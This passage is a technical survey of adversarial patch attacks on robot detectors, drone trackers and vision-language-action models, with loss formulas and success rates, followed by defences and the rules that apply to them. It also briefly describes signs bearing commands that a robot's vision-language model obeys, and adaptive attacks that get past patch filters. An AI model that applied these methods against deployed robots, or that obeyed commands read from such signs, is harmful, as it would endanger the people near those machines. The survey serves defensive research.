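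An attack can make a drone that follows a person fly too close by shrinking the detector's box, without hiding the person. Suppose the drone keeps its distance by keeping the person's box 160 pixels high, which corresponds to 8 metres for a person 1.8 metres tall and the camera described above. If a pattern makes the detector report a box half as high as the person, the drone flies closer until that box reaches 160 pixels, at 4 metres. A box around a patch a quarter of the person's height would bring it to 2 metres. The confidence score can stay high throughout, so a confidence threshold does not stop the attack. *FlyTrap* describes such an attack, in which a patterned umbrella draws a following drone towards the person holding it.

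### Attacks inside the Robot Operating System

Many robots use the Robot Operating System (ROS), in which separate programs called nodes exchange messages. One node may send camera images to another that runs the detector. An attacker who has broken into the robot's network can change the images before they reach the detector, and so does not need to print anything or account for lighting and distance.

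Wu, Yunas and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Detection*, used this route to make YOLOv3 and YOLOv4 report objects that did not exist. Their attack computes a faint pattern while the robot is running and adds it to a chosen region:

x′ = x + m ⊙ δ.

The mask m is 1 inside the region and 0 outside, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. A patch replaces what is in the region, whereas this overlay leaves the original picture visible underneath. The researchers describe three quantities that an attacker can maximise:

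- max_i (o_i · c_it) raises the single most promising box i for a chosen class t, such as stop sign.
- Σ_i (o_i · c_it) raises many boxes of the chosen class.
- Σ_i Σ_k (o_i · c_ik) raises boxes of any class k.

For a 416 by 416 pixel image, the sums cover 10,647 candidate boxes. The attacks succeeded in about 90 per cent of cases within about 20 iterations. The size of the overlay strongly affected the result, but its proportions did not. Wu and colleagues ran the attack in a simulator, on a laptop and on a small wheeled robot.

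The success rate counts false boxes, so it does not measure how far the robot strayed from its path. An attacker with this much access could also overwrite the robot's commands directly, as Nguyen, Lee and Husain did on small research cars. Changing the image may be harder to trace, because the robot's commands match its detections and the log looks like that of an ordinary detector error.

### Patches against models that output actions

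Some newer robots have no separate detector. A vision-language-action (VLA) model takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and returns motor commands. A typical command has seven numbers: three to move the hand, three to turn it and one for the gripper. World action models work similarly but also predict how the scene will change. Neither type has to produce object detections or confidence scores as an intermediate step.

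An attacker therefore needs another quantity to optimise. One option is to make the model's internal features for the patched image as different as possible from those for the clean one. If h(x) is the vector of features for image x, the attacker can maximise

D = 1 − cos(h(x′), h(x)),

which is 0 when the two vectors point the same way and 2 when they are opposite. This does not specify a wrong movement. It relies on the later layers producing a useless one from the distorted features.

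Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, combined such a loss with two others. One draws the model's attention from the task to the patch, and the other makes the patch's features resemble words such as "left" or "pick up" and differ from the actual instruction. They optimised the patches on versions of OpenVLA, a public VLA model, and transferred them to other models. The patches covered 5 per cent of the image. The tests used LIBERO, a simulator with four groups of ten tasks, and each rate comes from 400 runs:

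| Tasks completed, in per cent | No patch | Patch optimised on simulated images | Patch optimised on real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model for all tasks | 98.25 | 5.75 | 40.25 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model per task group | 97.00 | 43.50 | 61.50 |
| π0 | 92.00 | 86.00 | 83.50 |

OpenVLA-OFT is a retrained version of OpenVLA, so the patch transferred between closely related models. π0 has a different architecture and different training data, and its success rate fell by only 6 to 8.5 points. In the same study, a patch of random noise lowered the original OpenVLA's success rate by about 5 points, so the optimised pattern may have contributed little to the small drop on π0.

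The last column describes what Lu and colleagues call the physical setting, but the robot was still simulated. They suggest that smooth trajectories and mechanical redundancy help a real robot compensate for wrong commands, but this cannot explain a gap measured in a simulator. The mismatch between real training images and simulated test images is a more likely cause. They also tried three tasks on a real robot, three times each, and the patch made all nine attempts fail. This result is promising for an attacker, but the sample is very small.

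### Where the patch lies

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *One Patch, Many Policies*, placed a square patch with sides of 25 centimetres under the object that the robot had to handle. They optimised it on FastWAM, a world action model, and tested it in LIBERO on FastWAM and four other models. They also tried a random pattern of the same size in the same place:

| Tasks completed, in per cent | No patch | Random patch | Optimised patch | Loss due to the pattern, in points |
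|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM | 95.50 | 62.25 | 32.50 | 29.75 |
| LaWAM | 99.00 | 92.25 | 36.75 | 55.50 |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.50 | 86.00 | 38.75 | 47.25 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.25 | 87.50 | 50.00 | 37.50 |
| π0 | 93.00 | 76.25 | 26.00 | 50.25 |

These figures are for the version of the patch that maximises D. π0 was much more vulnerable here than in the earlier study. Liu and colleagues also rebuilt the attack of Lu and colleagues with FastWAM as the substitute model and put that patch under the object, which lowered π0's success rate to 49 per cent. The apparent resistance of π0 therefore depended on the attacker's choices. Because the substitute model and the patch's position changed together, the comparison cannot show how much each contributed.

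The patch's position had such a large effect that a random patch under the object disrupted FastWAM more than an optimised patch elsewhere on the table. FastWAM completed 62 per cent of its tasks with the random patch under the object, compared with 73 to 86 per cent when the optimised patch lay at one of three fixed places on the table.

An attacker can also choose which object the robot fails to handle. In six tasks with two movable objects, the researchers moved the patch under the second one. The five models completed 7 of 300 runs. In 265 of the 293 failures, the robot had already finished with the first object, so an operator who watched only the beginning would have seen nothing wrong. The researchers had optimised the patch on a group of tasks that included these six, and they did not compare it with a random patch here, so part of the effect may again come from placing any pattern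 there.

Liu and colleagues state that printed patches also disrupted a real robot, but the main paper gives no success rate for this test.

### An object that draws the gripper towards it

A flat patch looks narrow when a wrist camera views it from the side, so Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Patch*, optimised the surface colours of a whole object. They attacked a small network that uses the camera's images to move a gripper to a soup can. Like a VLA model, the network turns images directly into movements, but it is much simpler.

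The moving camera creates a particular problem for the attacker. If the pattern merely pushes the arm off course, it may leave the picture, and the network then sees a normal scene and recovers. The researchers solved this by making the gripper move towards the adversarial object, which keeps it in view. The main part of their loss is

L = 1 − cos(v, u) + 0.1 · d,

where v is the direction in which the gripper would point after the next movement, u is the direction from there to the adversarial object, and d is the remaining distance. A further term shifts the network's attention from the can to the adversarial object.

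In simulation, this attack drew the gripper to the wrong object in 80 per cent of runs. A version that only maximised the movement error almost never did so, and stopped the gripper from reaching the can in just 15 per cent of runs.

The researchers also compared the object with a flat patch optimised the same way. Seen from nearly straight ahead, the object drew the gripper in 78 per cent of runs and the patch in 73 per cent. At angles of 70 to 90 degrees, the rates were 34 per cent for the object and 11 per cent for the patch. Against three other network architectures, the object succeeded in 57 to 71 per cent of runs.

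They then tested printed cubes and cylinders with a real arm in two settings, with 30 trials for each combination. A trial counted as successful if the gripper came within 10 centimetres of the adversarial object and was closer to it than to anything else.

| Real arm | Drawn to the adversarial object | Did not reach the intended object |
|---|---|---|
| First setting, cube | 18 of 30 | 22 of 30 |
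| First setting, cylinder | 22 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| Second setting, cube | 15 of 30 | 18 of 30 |
| Second setting, cylinder | 16 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

The gripper went to the wrong object in 71 of 120 trials, or 59 per cent, compared with 72 to 76 per cent in matching simulations. Lee and colleagues give no failure rate for the real arm without the adversarial object, so some of the 82 failures in the last column may have had other causes. The 71 movements to the wrong object are better evidence, because an arm that failed for other reasons would seldom reach that object. In the first setting, the rate fell to 43 per cent when other objects partly hid the adversarial one and to 37 per cent under changing light. The arm only had to reach an object, so the experiment did not test grasping.

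### What a robot loses without a score

A detector reports no objects when every score is below the threshold, and the software that receives its output can respond by stopping the machine. An action model returns a movement for every image, including images unlike anything in its training data. Unless the designers add a separate check, the robot does not pause when the model is uncertain.

A robot arm whose model outputs only seven motor commands also lacks a list of detected objects. Software can check a box against the previous frame or a second sensor, even if the box comes from a vision-language model that gives no score. The motor commands do not show which object the arm is reaching for, which makes accidents harder to investigate.

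Action models are also harder to test than detectors. A tester can see how far a patch lowered a detector's score, even if the detector still reports the object. Tests of an action model mostly show whether the robot completed the task, so the tester needs many runs to measure a small change. At a success rate of 86 per cent, even 400 runs leave a margin of error of more than 3 percentage points.

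Action models contain quantities that could partly replace the score. Some produce each command as a series of tokens and assign a probability to every token, so software could pause the robot when those probabilities are low. Others, including π0, turn random noise into a movement. Running such a model several times with different noise shows how much the proposed movements differ. If three runs send the gripper left and two send it right, the robot should probably wait.

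Both quantities measure how certain the model is about a movement, and it can be certain about a wrong one. A patch that only distorts the features may produce scattered movements, which such a check could detect. An object that consistently attracts the gripper may produce five nearly identical movements towards it, which the check could miss. An attacker who knows about the check could also add a loss term that rewards agreement between the movements, much as overconfidence attacks on classifiers raise the score of a wrong label. The experiments above do not show how well either check would work.

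Written text can cause the same failure without distorting what the model sees. *CHAI* (2026) describes signs with commands that a robot's vision-language model reads and treats as instructions, for example when a drone is choosing where to land. The model may read such a sign correctly and with high certainty, so a check for low certainty would not stop the robot from obeying it.

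## Defences and how well they hold

A defence can change the confidence threshold, the detector itself, the image before it reaches the detector, or what the software does with the detections. Many tests use patches made for the undefended detector, so they measure the defence only against an attacker who doesn't know about it. In an adaptive attack, the attacker optimises the pattern against the detector and its defence together. If g is a filter that cleans the image and f is the detector, the attacker minimises L_adv(f(g(x′))) instead of L_adv(f(x′)).

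Some defences contain a step that blocks gradients, such as a cut-off that turns each pixel's patch probability into a yes or no. A small change to the image almost never changes that answer, so the gradient is zero and a simple gradient-based attack makes no progress. This does not make the defence robust, because the attacker can apply the cut-off when computing the output and ignore it when computing the gradient, which often gives a useful search direction. Liu, Levine and colleagues (2021) attacked their own defence this way in *Segment and Complete*.

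### Lowering the threshold

Lowering the detector's confidence threshold requires no training and no extra computation in the network. At a threshold of 0.1, an attacker has to lower the logit of the pedestrian who scores 0.86 by 4.0, more than twice as much as at 0.5. A lower threshold recovers every object whose score after the attack falls between the new threshold and the old one. Tests by Liang and colleagues showed that this can be nearly all the patched people with one detector and only a small share with another.

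Lowering the confidence threshold causes more false alarms. In the tests of *AdROD*, high-scoring detections were rarely false, but those scoring below 0.5 could be either attacked stop signs or ordinary mistakes. A lower threshold accepts both, because the score alone cannot distinguish them.

Lowering the score threshold adds fewer false alarms when the detector has been fine-tuned on the scene. Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, studied cars with adversarial patches on their roofs, filmed by a fixed camera above a side street. A YOLOv3 model fine-tuned on that street gave the patched cars an average score of only 0.14, so a threshold of 0.5 would have removed nearly all of them. But its average precision was 0.95 because the cars still scored higher than almost everything else in the images. A much lower threshold would therefore have recovered many of them with few false alarms.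 Without fine-tuning, the average score was also 0.14, but average precision was only 0.19, so a lower threshold would have let in many false detections along with the cars.

Neither study tested an attacker who knows the threshold is lower. Such an attacker would keep optimising until the scores fell below the new value, though Pham and colleagues found that this takes a stronger perturbation. The lower threshold also makes it easier to insert a false object. A designer can limit both problems by lowering the threshold only where the tracker expects a known object, so that the system still discards weak detections elsewhere.

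### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training shows the network attacked images with the correct labels. It solves two nested problems:

θ* = arg min_θ E_{x,y}[max_p L(f(A(x, p); θ), y)].

The inner problem is to find the patch p that most raises the detector's training loss L when the function A pastes it into image x. The outer problem is to adjust the weights θ to lower the loss on the patched image. If the search for each patch takes ten gradient steps, each weight update needs about eleven passes instead of one. This training doesn't make the network larger, so it runs at the same speed.

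*PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) made adversarial training computationally practical for detectors. Each object in a training image has a 50 per cent chance of carrying a square patch, with sides equal to 28 per cent of the box's diagonal. The patch is placed randomly near the middle of the box, because the network could learn to infer the box's edges from a fixed position. The method divides the patch into 64 squares and keeps the half where the loss is most sensitive to changes in the pixels. It also adds faint noise of up to 4 brightness steps to the whole image. A single backward pass computes the gradients for both the weights and the perturbation, so the method needs about as much computation as standard training.

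The table shows average precision for detecting people under digital attacks by someone with full access to the trained model. AdvPatch is the patch by Thys and colleagues. AdvTexture and AdvCaT are patterns that cover a person's clothes.

| Average precision, in per cent | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, standard training | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Faster R-CNN, PBCAT | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |
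| FCOS, standard training | 53.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| FCOS, PBCAT | 58.0 | 55.1 | 26.0 |
| DN-DETR, standard training | 2.4 | 0.3 | 2.8 |
| DN-DETR, PBCAT | 56.3 | 16.8 | 56.8 |

Faster R-CNN's average precision on unattacked photographs fell only from 96.2 to 95.4 per cent. The benefit varies a lot between detectors, and FCOS gained only 4 points against the ordinary patch. Li and colleagues also ran the Faster R-CNN model on four videos of people wearing printed adversarial clothing. The model detected the people in most frames, but Li and colleagues give no detection rate.

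Training on square patches alone gave an average precision of 35.4 per cent against AdvPatch, slightly worse than no defence. Adding the faint noise raised it to 72.8 per cent. It is surprising that the noise helps so much against printed patterns, since such noise could not itself be printed on a coat. Li and colleagues suggest that it prevents the network from adapting too closely to the patches used in training. Enlarging those patches made the results worse, perhaps because a large patch destroys too much of the object.

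Adversarial training can fail when an attack differs from the training examples. In *AdROD*'s tests, training a small YOLO model on patched stop signs reduced one attack's success rate on stop signs from 73 to 19 per cent. But attacks using square patches on people succeeded 65 per cent of the time against the trained model, compared with 59 per cent against the undefended one. A robot's designer therefore has to include every class that matters in the adversarial training. As with the classifiers in the calibration attacks, this training can also lower confidence on ordinary images, so the detector may need a new confidence threshold.

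#### ARMOR for small datasets

Detectors for drones and fixed overhead cameras often have only a few hundred labelled training images. ARMOR places a patch of random pixels on the middle of each object instead of searching for the worst patch. It also blackens everything outside the objects' boxes, so the network learns to recognise cars from the cars themselves.

Training only on blackened images taught the detector to treat any visible region as an object, and average precision on clean images dropped to 0.64. ARMOR therefore has three phases: ordinary fine-tuning, fine-tuning on blackened images, and fine-tuning on a mixture of blackened and complete images. The mixture restored average precision to 1.00.

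| Average objectness of the cars | Not fine-tuned | Ordinary fine-tuning | ARMOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Digital patch made for the first model | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| Digital patch made for the model under test | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.62 |
| Printed patch made for the first model | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.75 |

The average score was 0.62 with a standard deviation of 0.20, so about 27 per cent of the cars would fall below the usual threshold of 0.5 if the scores were roughly normally distributed. The strongest of several further adaptive attacks started from a random pattern and lowered the average to 0.48, which is just below the threshold but still well above what ordinary fine-tuning achieved.

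Wang and colleagues' test on the street scene used only 63 images. A second dataset, filmed by a drone over a car park, gave similar results, with an average score of 0.71 under adaptive attack. Motion blur caused a clear loss even without an attack. On small model cars in motion, the average score was 0.65 with ARMOR and 0.95 with ordinary fine-tuning. When the cars carried printed patches, ARMOR averaged 0.59 and ordinary fine-tuning averaged 0.23. ARMOR changes only the training, so it should not slow the detector, but Wang and colleagues do not report running times.

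#### AdROD and a detector that keeps changing

AdROD uses a different detector for every frame, so an attacker cannot prepare a patch for the exact model in use. A small generator network turns random numbers into changes to the detector's weights:

Θ′ = Θ + B · A.

Ten versions of the detector examine each frame. Each version receives the image with its pixels shuffled within 4-by-4 blocks, in an order it has learned to handle. The training uses no attacked images. Θ holds the original weights of one layer, and the generator produces two thin matrices, B and A. For a small YOLO model, this reduces the generators' size from 635 million parameters to about 10 million.

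Keeping every object that any of the ten versions reported would combine their false alarms and lower mAP on clean images from 56.2 to 42.4 per cent. The versions' objectness scores differ widely around an attacked stop sign but tend to be similar around an ordinary false alarm. AdROD therefore keeps all detections that score at least 0.5, and below that only those at the ten positions where objectness varies most. It then merges the result with the output of the unchanged detector, which brings mAP back to 54.1 per cent.

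| Success of digital hiding attacks, in per cent | No defence | Training on patched stop signs | AdROD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign, SysAdv patch | 72.8 | 19.0 | 19.5 |
| Person, square patch | 58.7 | 64.6 | 8.8 |
| Traffic light, wide patch | 72.9 | 48.3 | 20.2 |
| Car, patch in a fixed place | 91.3 | 61.4 | 24.7 |

With a printed patch on a real stop sign outdoors, the attack succeeded in an average of 2.5 per cent of frames. In recordings from another vehicle and camera, one patch's success rate fell from 76 to 31 per cent and another's fell from 72 to 22 per cent.

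Running ten detectors takes about 13 times as long as running one. On an embedded computer, AdROD processed 5.4 frames per second instead of 67, so a car at 40 km/h covers 2 metres between frames. A second mode runs the ordinary detector until a tracked object disappears abruptly and stays missing for three frames. It then tries one version of the detector after another until the object reappears. This mode takes 3 per cent longer than the ordinary detector in normal driving and about five times as long under attack. In the outdoor test, the patch succeeded in 5.8 per cent of frames.

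The on-demand mode cannot help if a patch hides an object from the moment it comes into view, because the tracker has no earlier detection of the object and cannot flag it as missing. In a simulator, neither mode missed a stop at speeds up to 35 km/h. At 40 km/h, the on-demand mode occasionally missed one, but the full mode did not. Both modes protect only against hidden, mislabelled or badly placed objects, so they do not stop false objects.

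Adaptive attackers who knew everything except the random numbers raised the success rate on stop signs from 19.5 to at most 25.7 per cent. This may understate what a determined attacker could do. When the attacker optimised one patch against ten generated versions instead of two, the patch's success against the undefended detector fell from 62 to 22 per cent. The search had evidently become too difficult for the method used, so a better search or more computing time might find stronger patches.

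### Finding the patch and removing it

A filter in front of the detector can find an adversarial patch and black it out, without any change to the detector. Finding a patch also alerts the robot to a possible attack. Even if the filter removes the patch perfectly, the detector still has to recognise the object from what remains visible, such as a pedestrian with part of the chest blacked out.

**Segment and Complete (SAC)** uses a network that classifies each pixel as part of a patch or not. Its designers trained the network on 55,000 images with patches, and then on patches optimised to evade it. An attacker may still cause gaps in the resulting mask, so a second step fills in the shape. It covers every square of side s that differs from the mask in at most a share γ of its s² pixels. For a patch of 100 by 100 pixels and a γ of 0.2, this step is guaranteed to cover the whole patch if the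 mask contains no more than 2,000 wrong pixels. The guarantee does not hold if the network makes more errors, or if the patch is not a square of an expected size.

On COCO, the filter left the mAP of Faster R-CNN on clean images at 49.0 per cent. On images with patches of 100 by 100 pixels, mAP was 45.0 per cent with the filter and 14.4 per cent without it. On photographs of printed patches, attacks meant to produce a chosen wrong class seldom worked even without the filter, which reduced their success rate from 7.97 to 2.17 per cent.

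**NAPGuard** uses a separate object detector to find patches. Its training method is meant to help it recognise natural-looking patches, such as a printed dog or flower.

**PAD** needs no examples of patches. As Jing, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PAD*, explain, it relies on two clues. The first is the mutual information between neighbouring regions,

I(A; B) = H(A) − H(A|B),

where H(A) is the uncertainty about region A, and H(A|B) is what remains of it once region B is known. A patch has little to do with its surroundings, so they should reveal little about each other. (As written, though, the formula for PAD's heat map gives higher values to regions that share more information.) The second clue is image quality. PAD compresses the picture again at several settings and looks for regions that change by a different amount from the rest, which suggests that they came from another source.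 It combines both clues, uses a general segmentation model called SAM to find exact outlines, and fills the suspicious regions with black.

*PatchBlock* (2026) describes a lighter filter for small onboard computers that also looks for unusual values of mutual information. The paper assumes that the attacker knows the defence, and states that an adaptive attack may reduce the filter's protection.

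#### Eleven defences on the same patches

Each of these filters did well in its designers' own tests, which used different patches and detectors. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, compared eleven defences on the same 94,000 images, which contained 94 patches from 13 attacks. The attackers knew the detectors but not the defences. The lowest value in the table is the worst result for any combination of detector and attack.

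| Average precision for people, in per cent | Mean over 11 detectors | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 30.7 | – |
| Segment and Complete | 60.9 | 20.6 |
| NAPGuard | 75.9 | 46.9 |
| PAD | 76.1 | 41.0 |
| NutNet | 76.5 | 55.8 |

NutNet, which uses a generative model to recognise image regions that look unlike ordinary photographs, gave the best protection on average and by far the best in the worst case. NAPGuard located the patches most accurately, so the defence that finds patches best does not necessarily protect the detector best. PAD took about 30 seconds per image, which is too slow for a moving robot. Segment and Complete was the fastest, but in the tests in *AdROD* it still made detection take 5.6 times as long as with the plain detector.

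Zheng and colleagues tested the defences on photographs of 30 printed patches, taken from up to 9 metres away at various angles and light levels. Defences that had done well on digital images generally did well here too, but several of them overtook PAD. PAD still found the patches, but it often mistook people for patches too and blacked out the person the detector was supposed to find. One likely reason is that a camera captures and compresses a printed patch together with its surroundings, which weakens PAD's second clue.

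The filters that learn from examples depend heavily on the patches they were trained on. With Segment and Complete, average precision against a pattern called AdvCloak was 4 per cent. It rose to 71 per cent after Zheng and colleagues retrained the filter on their larger collection, which did not include AdvCloak. In *AdROD*'s tests, the original filter did not change the success rates of four attacks on stop signs, but it reduced the success rate of a square patch on people from 59 to 12 per cent.

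#### When the attacker knows the filter

Zheng and colleagues found in adaptive tests that attackers easily bypassed Segment and Complete, while PAD's protection remained largely intact. They attribute PAD's resistance to the complexity of SAM, which makes useful gradients hard to obtain. This calls for caution, because an attacker might compute gradients using a simpler approximation of SAM. Segment and Complete's designers had also reported good results under adaptive attack, but later teams found ways around it.

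Li and colleagues ran adaptive attacks on several filters placed in front of Faster R-CNN. Against AdvPatch, the undefended detector had an average precision of 37 per cent. Average precision was 47 per cent with NAPGuard, 57 with Segment and Complete, and 64 with Jedi, a filter that looks for regions with unusually high information content. The PBCAT model reached 78 per cent. Against patterns that cover all of a person's clothes, none of these three filters reached 3 per cent. A filter can hardly succeed there, since removing the pattern would also remove most of the person.

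Defenders can also train a filter against attacks that take it into account. In *Adversarial Pixel Masking*, Chiang, Chan and Wu (2021) put a masking network in front of a fixed, pre-trained YOLOv3 and trained the masking network against patches optimised through both networks. On COCO, this lowered clean mAP only from 52.3 to 52.0 per cent. Under the strongest attack, mAP was 46.8 per cent, compared with 41.9 for adversarial training of the detector itself and 26.1 without a defence. The system processed over 30 frames per second on another dataset of people.

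The strongest attack used 30 optimisation steps, whereas Liu and colleagues used 200. The undefended detector's mAP was still falling between 20 and 30 steps, so the patches had not reached full strength. The results support training a filter against informed attackers, but they do not show how this filter would perform against a longer attack.

### What a certificate proves

A certified defence comes with a proof that no patch meeting stated conditions, such as a maximum size, can defeat it. The proof covers attackers who know the defence, so evaluators don't need to try every adaptive attack within those conditions. It applies to individual objects, and evaluators measure the share of objects in a test set for which it succeeds.

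*DetectorGuard* (2021) was the first general defence with provable guarantees against patches that hide objects. It runs an image classifier with proven robustness to patches alongside the ordinary detector, and uses it to mark regions that seem to contain an object. If the detector reports no box that accounts for such a region, the system raises an alert. An attacker therefore cannot hide a certified object without triggering the alert. The system does not recover the missing box, so the robot receives a warning without exact information about what is there.

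*ObjectSeeker* (2022) tries to recover an object that a patch has hidden. It draws a set of horizontal and vertical lines across the image, and for each line it covers first one side and then the other. The ordinary detector examines all the resulting pictures, and a final step merges repeated detections. If a patch lies entirely on one side of some line, covering that side removes all of it, whatever pattern the attacker chose. The defence then works if the detector can find the object in the uncovered part of the image.

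This defence works well for a patch next to the object and less well for one on it. Suppose a pedestrian's box is 100 pixels wide and 200 high, with a 50 by 50 pixel patch in the middle. A horizontal line just above the patch leaves the top 75 pixels, or 37.5 per cent of the box, and a vertical line beside it leaves only a strip 25 pixels wide. The detector has to recognise the person from the head and shoulders or from the legs, and a larger patch leaves less of the person visible.

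No attack within the certificate's conditions can hide a certified object, so attack results give an upper limit on the share of objects covered. In *AdROD*'s tests, patches on the objects still succeeded against ObjectSeeker in 76 per cent of cases for one stop sign attack and 91 per cent for one attack on cars. The certificate can therefore have covered at most about 24 per cent of those signs and 9 per cent of those cars. These limits are approximate because the tests also counted a badly placed box as a successful attack, while a certificate may accept a box around part of the object.

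Certified methods also gave less protection against an ordinary attack. In tests on YOLOv3 with one patch per image, Zheng and colleagues measured an average precision of 68.5 per cent for DetectorGuard and 69.2 per cent for ObjectSeeker, both certified, compared with 87.4 per cent for both NAPGuard and NutNet. A certified method's guarantee makes up for this weaker protection only in the cases its proof covers.

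ObjectSeeker is also slow. In the tests of *AdROD*, it took 97 times as long as the plain detector, which would mean about 1.4 seconds per image for a detector that runs at 67 frames per second. It must know the maximum number of patches in advance, and the number of combinations to check grows steeply with each additional patch. The guarantee does not cover an attacker who uses more or larger patches than the proof allows.

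### Checks outside the detector

PercepGuard, a research system from 2023, checks whether a detection makes sense by comparing the object's class with how its box moves and changes size over several frames. If the detector reports a person but the box moves like a car, PercepGuard flags a possible relabelling attack. An attacker who knows about this check must also make the box move like the false class. In tests against such attackers, adding the vehicle's own speed to the comparison made the attack harder.

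This check needs a track to examine, so it cannot detect an object that the detector never reported. It is also of little use against a relabelled road sign, because a stop sign and a speed limit sign move through the image in the same way. A track that ends in the middle of the image suggests a hidden object and starts AdROD's on-demand mode. A car that keeps signs in memory until it has passed them has similar protection once it has read the sign correctly.

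Comparing sensors adds another check, because an attacker must then deceive both consistently, as the simulated joint attacks on camera and LiDAR did. Software can respond to a disagreement before determining which sensor is right. If the LiDAR detects a solid object in the lane and the camera does not, the car can slow down while it collects more frames.

Slowing down helps a lot because braking distance grows with the square of speed. Halving the speed from 40 to 20 km/h cuts the braking distance from about 10 metres to 2.6, not counting the distance the car covers before the brakes act. In AdROD's outdoor test, the printed patch hid the stop sign from the undefended detector in every frame between 8 and 4 metres, but in only 46 per cent of frames closer than 4 metres. A car that had slowed to 20 km/h when the sign disappeared might still have stopped near the line.

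False alarms are again the difficulty. A check that is wrong in 0.1 per cent of frames raises nearly two alarms per minute at 30 frames per second. Requiring several suspicious frames in a row reduces these alarms but delays the reaction. An attacker who knows about the fallback can also trigger it deliberately, for example with a poster that is detected as a vehicle by the camera but not by the LiDAR. For a car in fast traffic, slowing gradually is safer than braking hard, and a driver or remote operator may have to take over.

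### What the rules require

No widely adopted rule sets a minimum detection rate for pedestrians or signs with adversarial patches on them. Existing rules require manufacturers to manage risks but largely let them choose the tests.

**ISO/PAS 8800**, published in December 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. Developers who follow it derive safety requirements for the AI system, choose suitable data, test the system and document their argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The specification is voluntary unless a contract or law makes it binding. It mainly addresses harm from the AI system's errors and inadequate outputs, while a separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434, covers vehicle cybersecurity engineering. An adversarial patch falls between the two fields because an attacker can use it to cause a perception error without breaking into any computer.

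**UN Regulation 155** is binding in the EU, Japan and other countries that apply it. Manufacturers of cars, vans, lorries, buses and some other vehicles must have a certified system for managing cyber risks throughout a vehicle's life. They must also assess the risks of each vehicle type, reduce them and test whether the measures work. In the EU, the regulation has applied to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. It does not require a test with adversarial patches, so whether a manufacturer performs one depends largely on its own risk assessment and on the approval authority.

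Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure. Where appropriate, they must also include measures against inputs designed to make a model err, which the Act calls adversarial examples or model evasion. The EU has postponed this duty to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that the Act covers directly.

The article does not apply directly to vehicles that need type approval. The Act leaves these to existing vehicle legislation and requires the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules under that legislation. Until such rules exist, a carmaker's duty to consider adversarial patches comes mainly from Regulation 155 and the general safety requirements for type approval, and neither specifies how well a detector must resist the patches.
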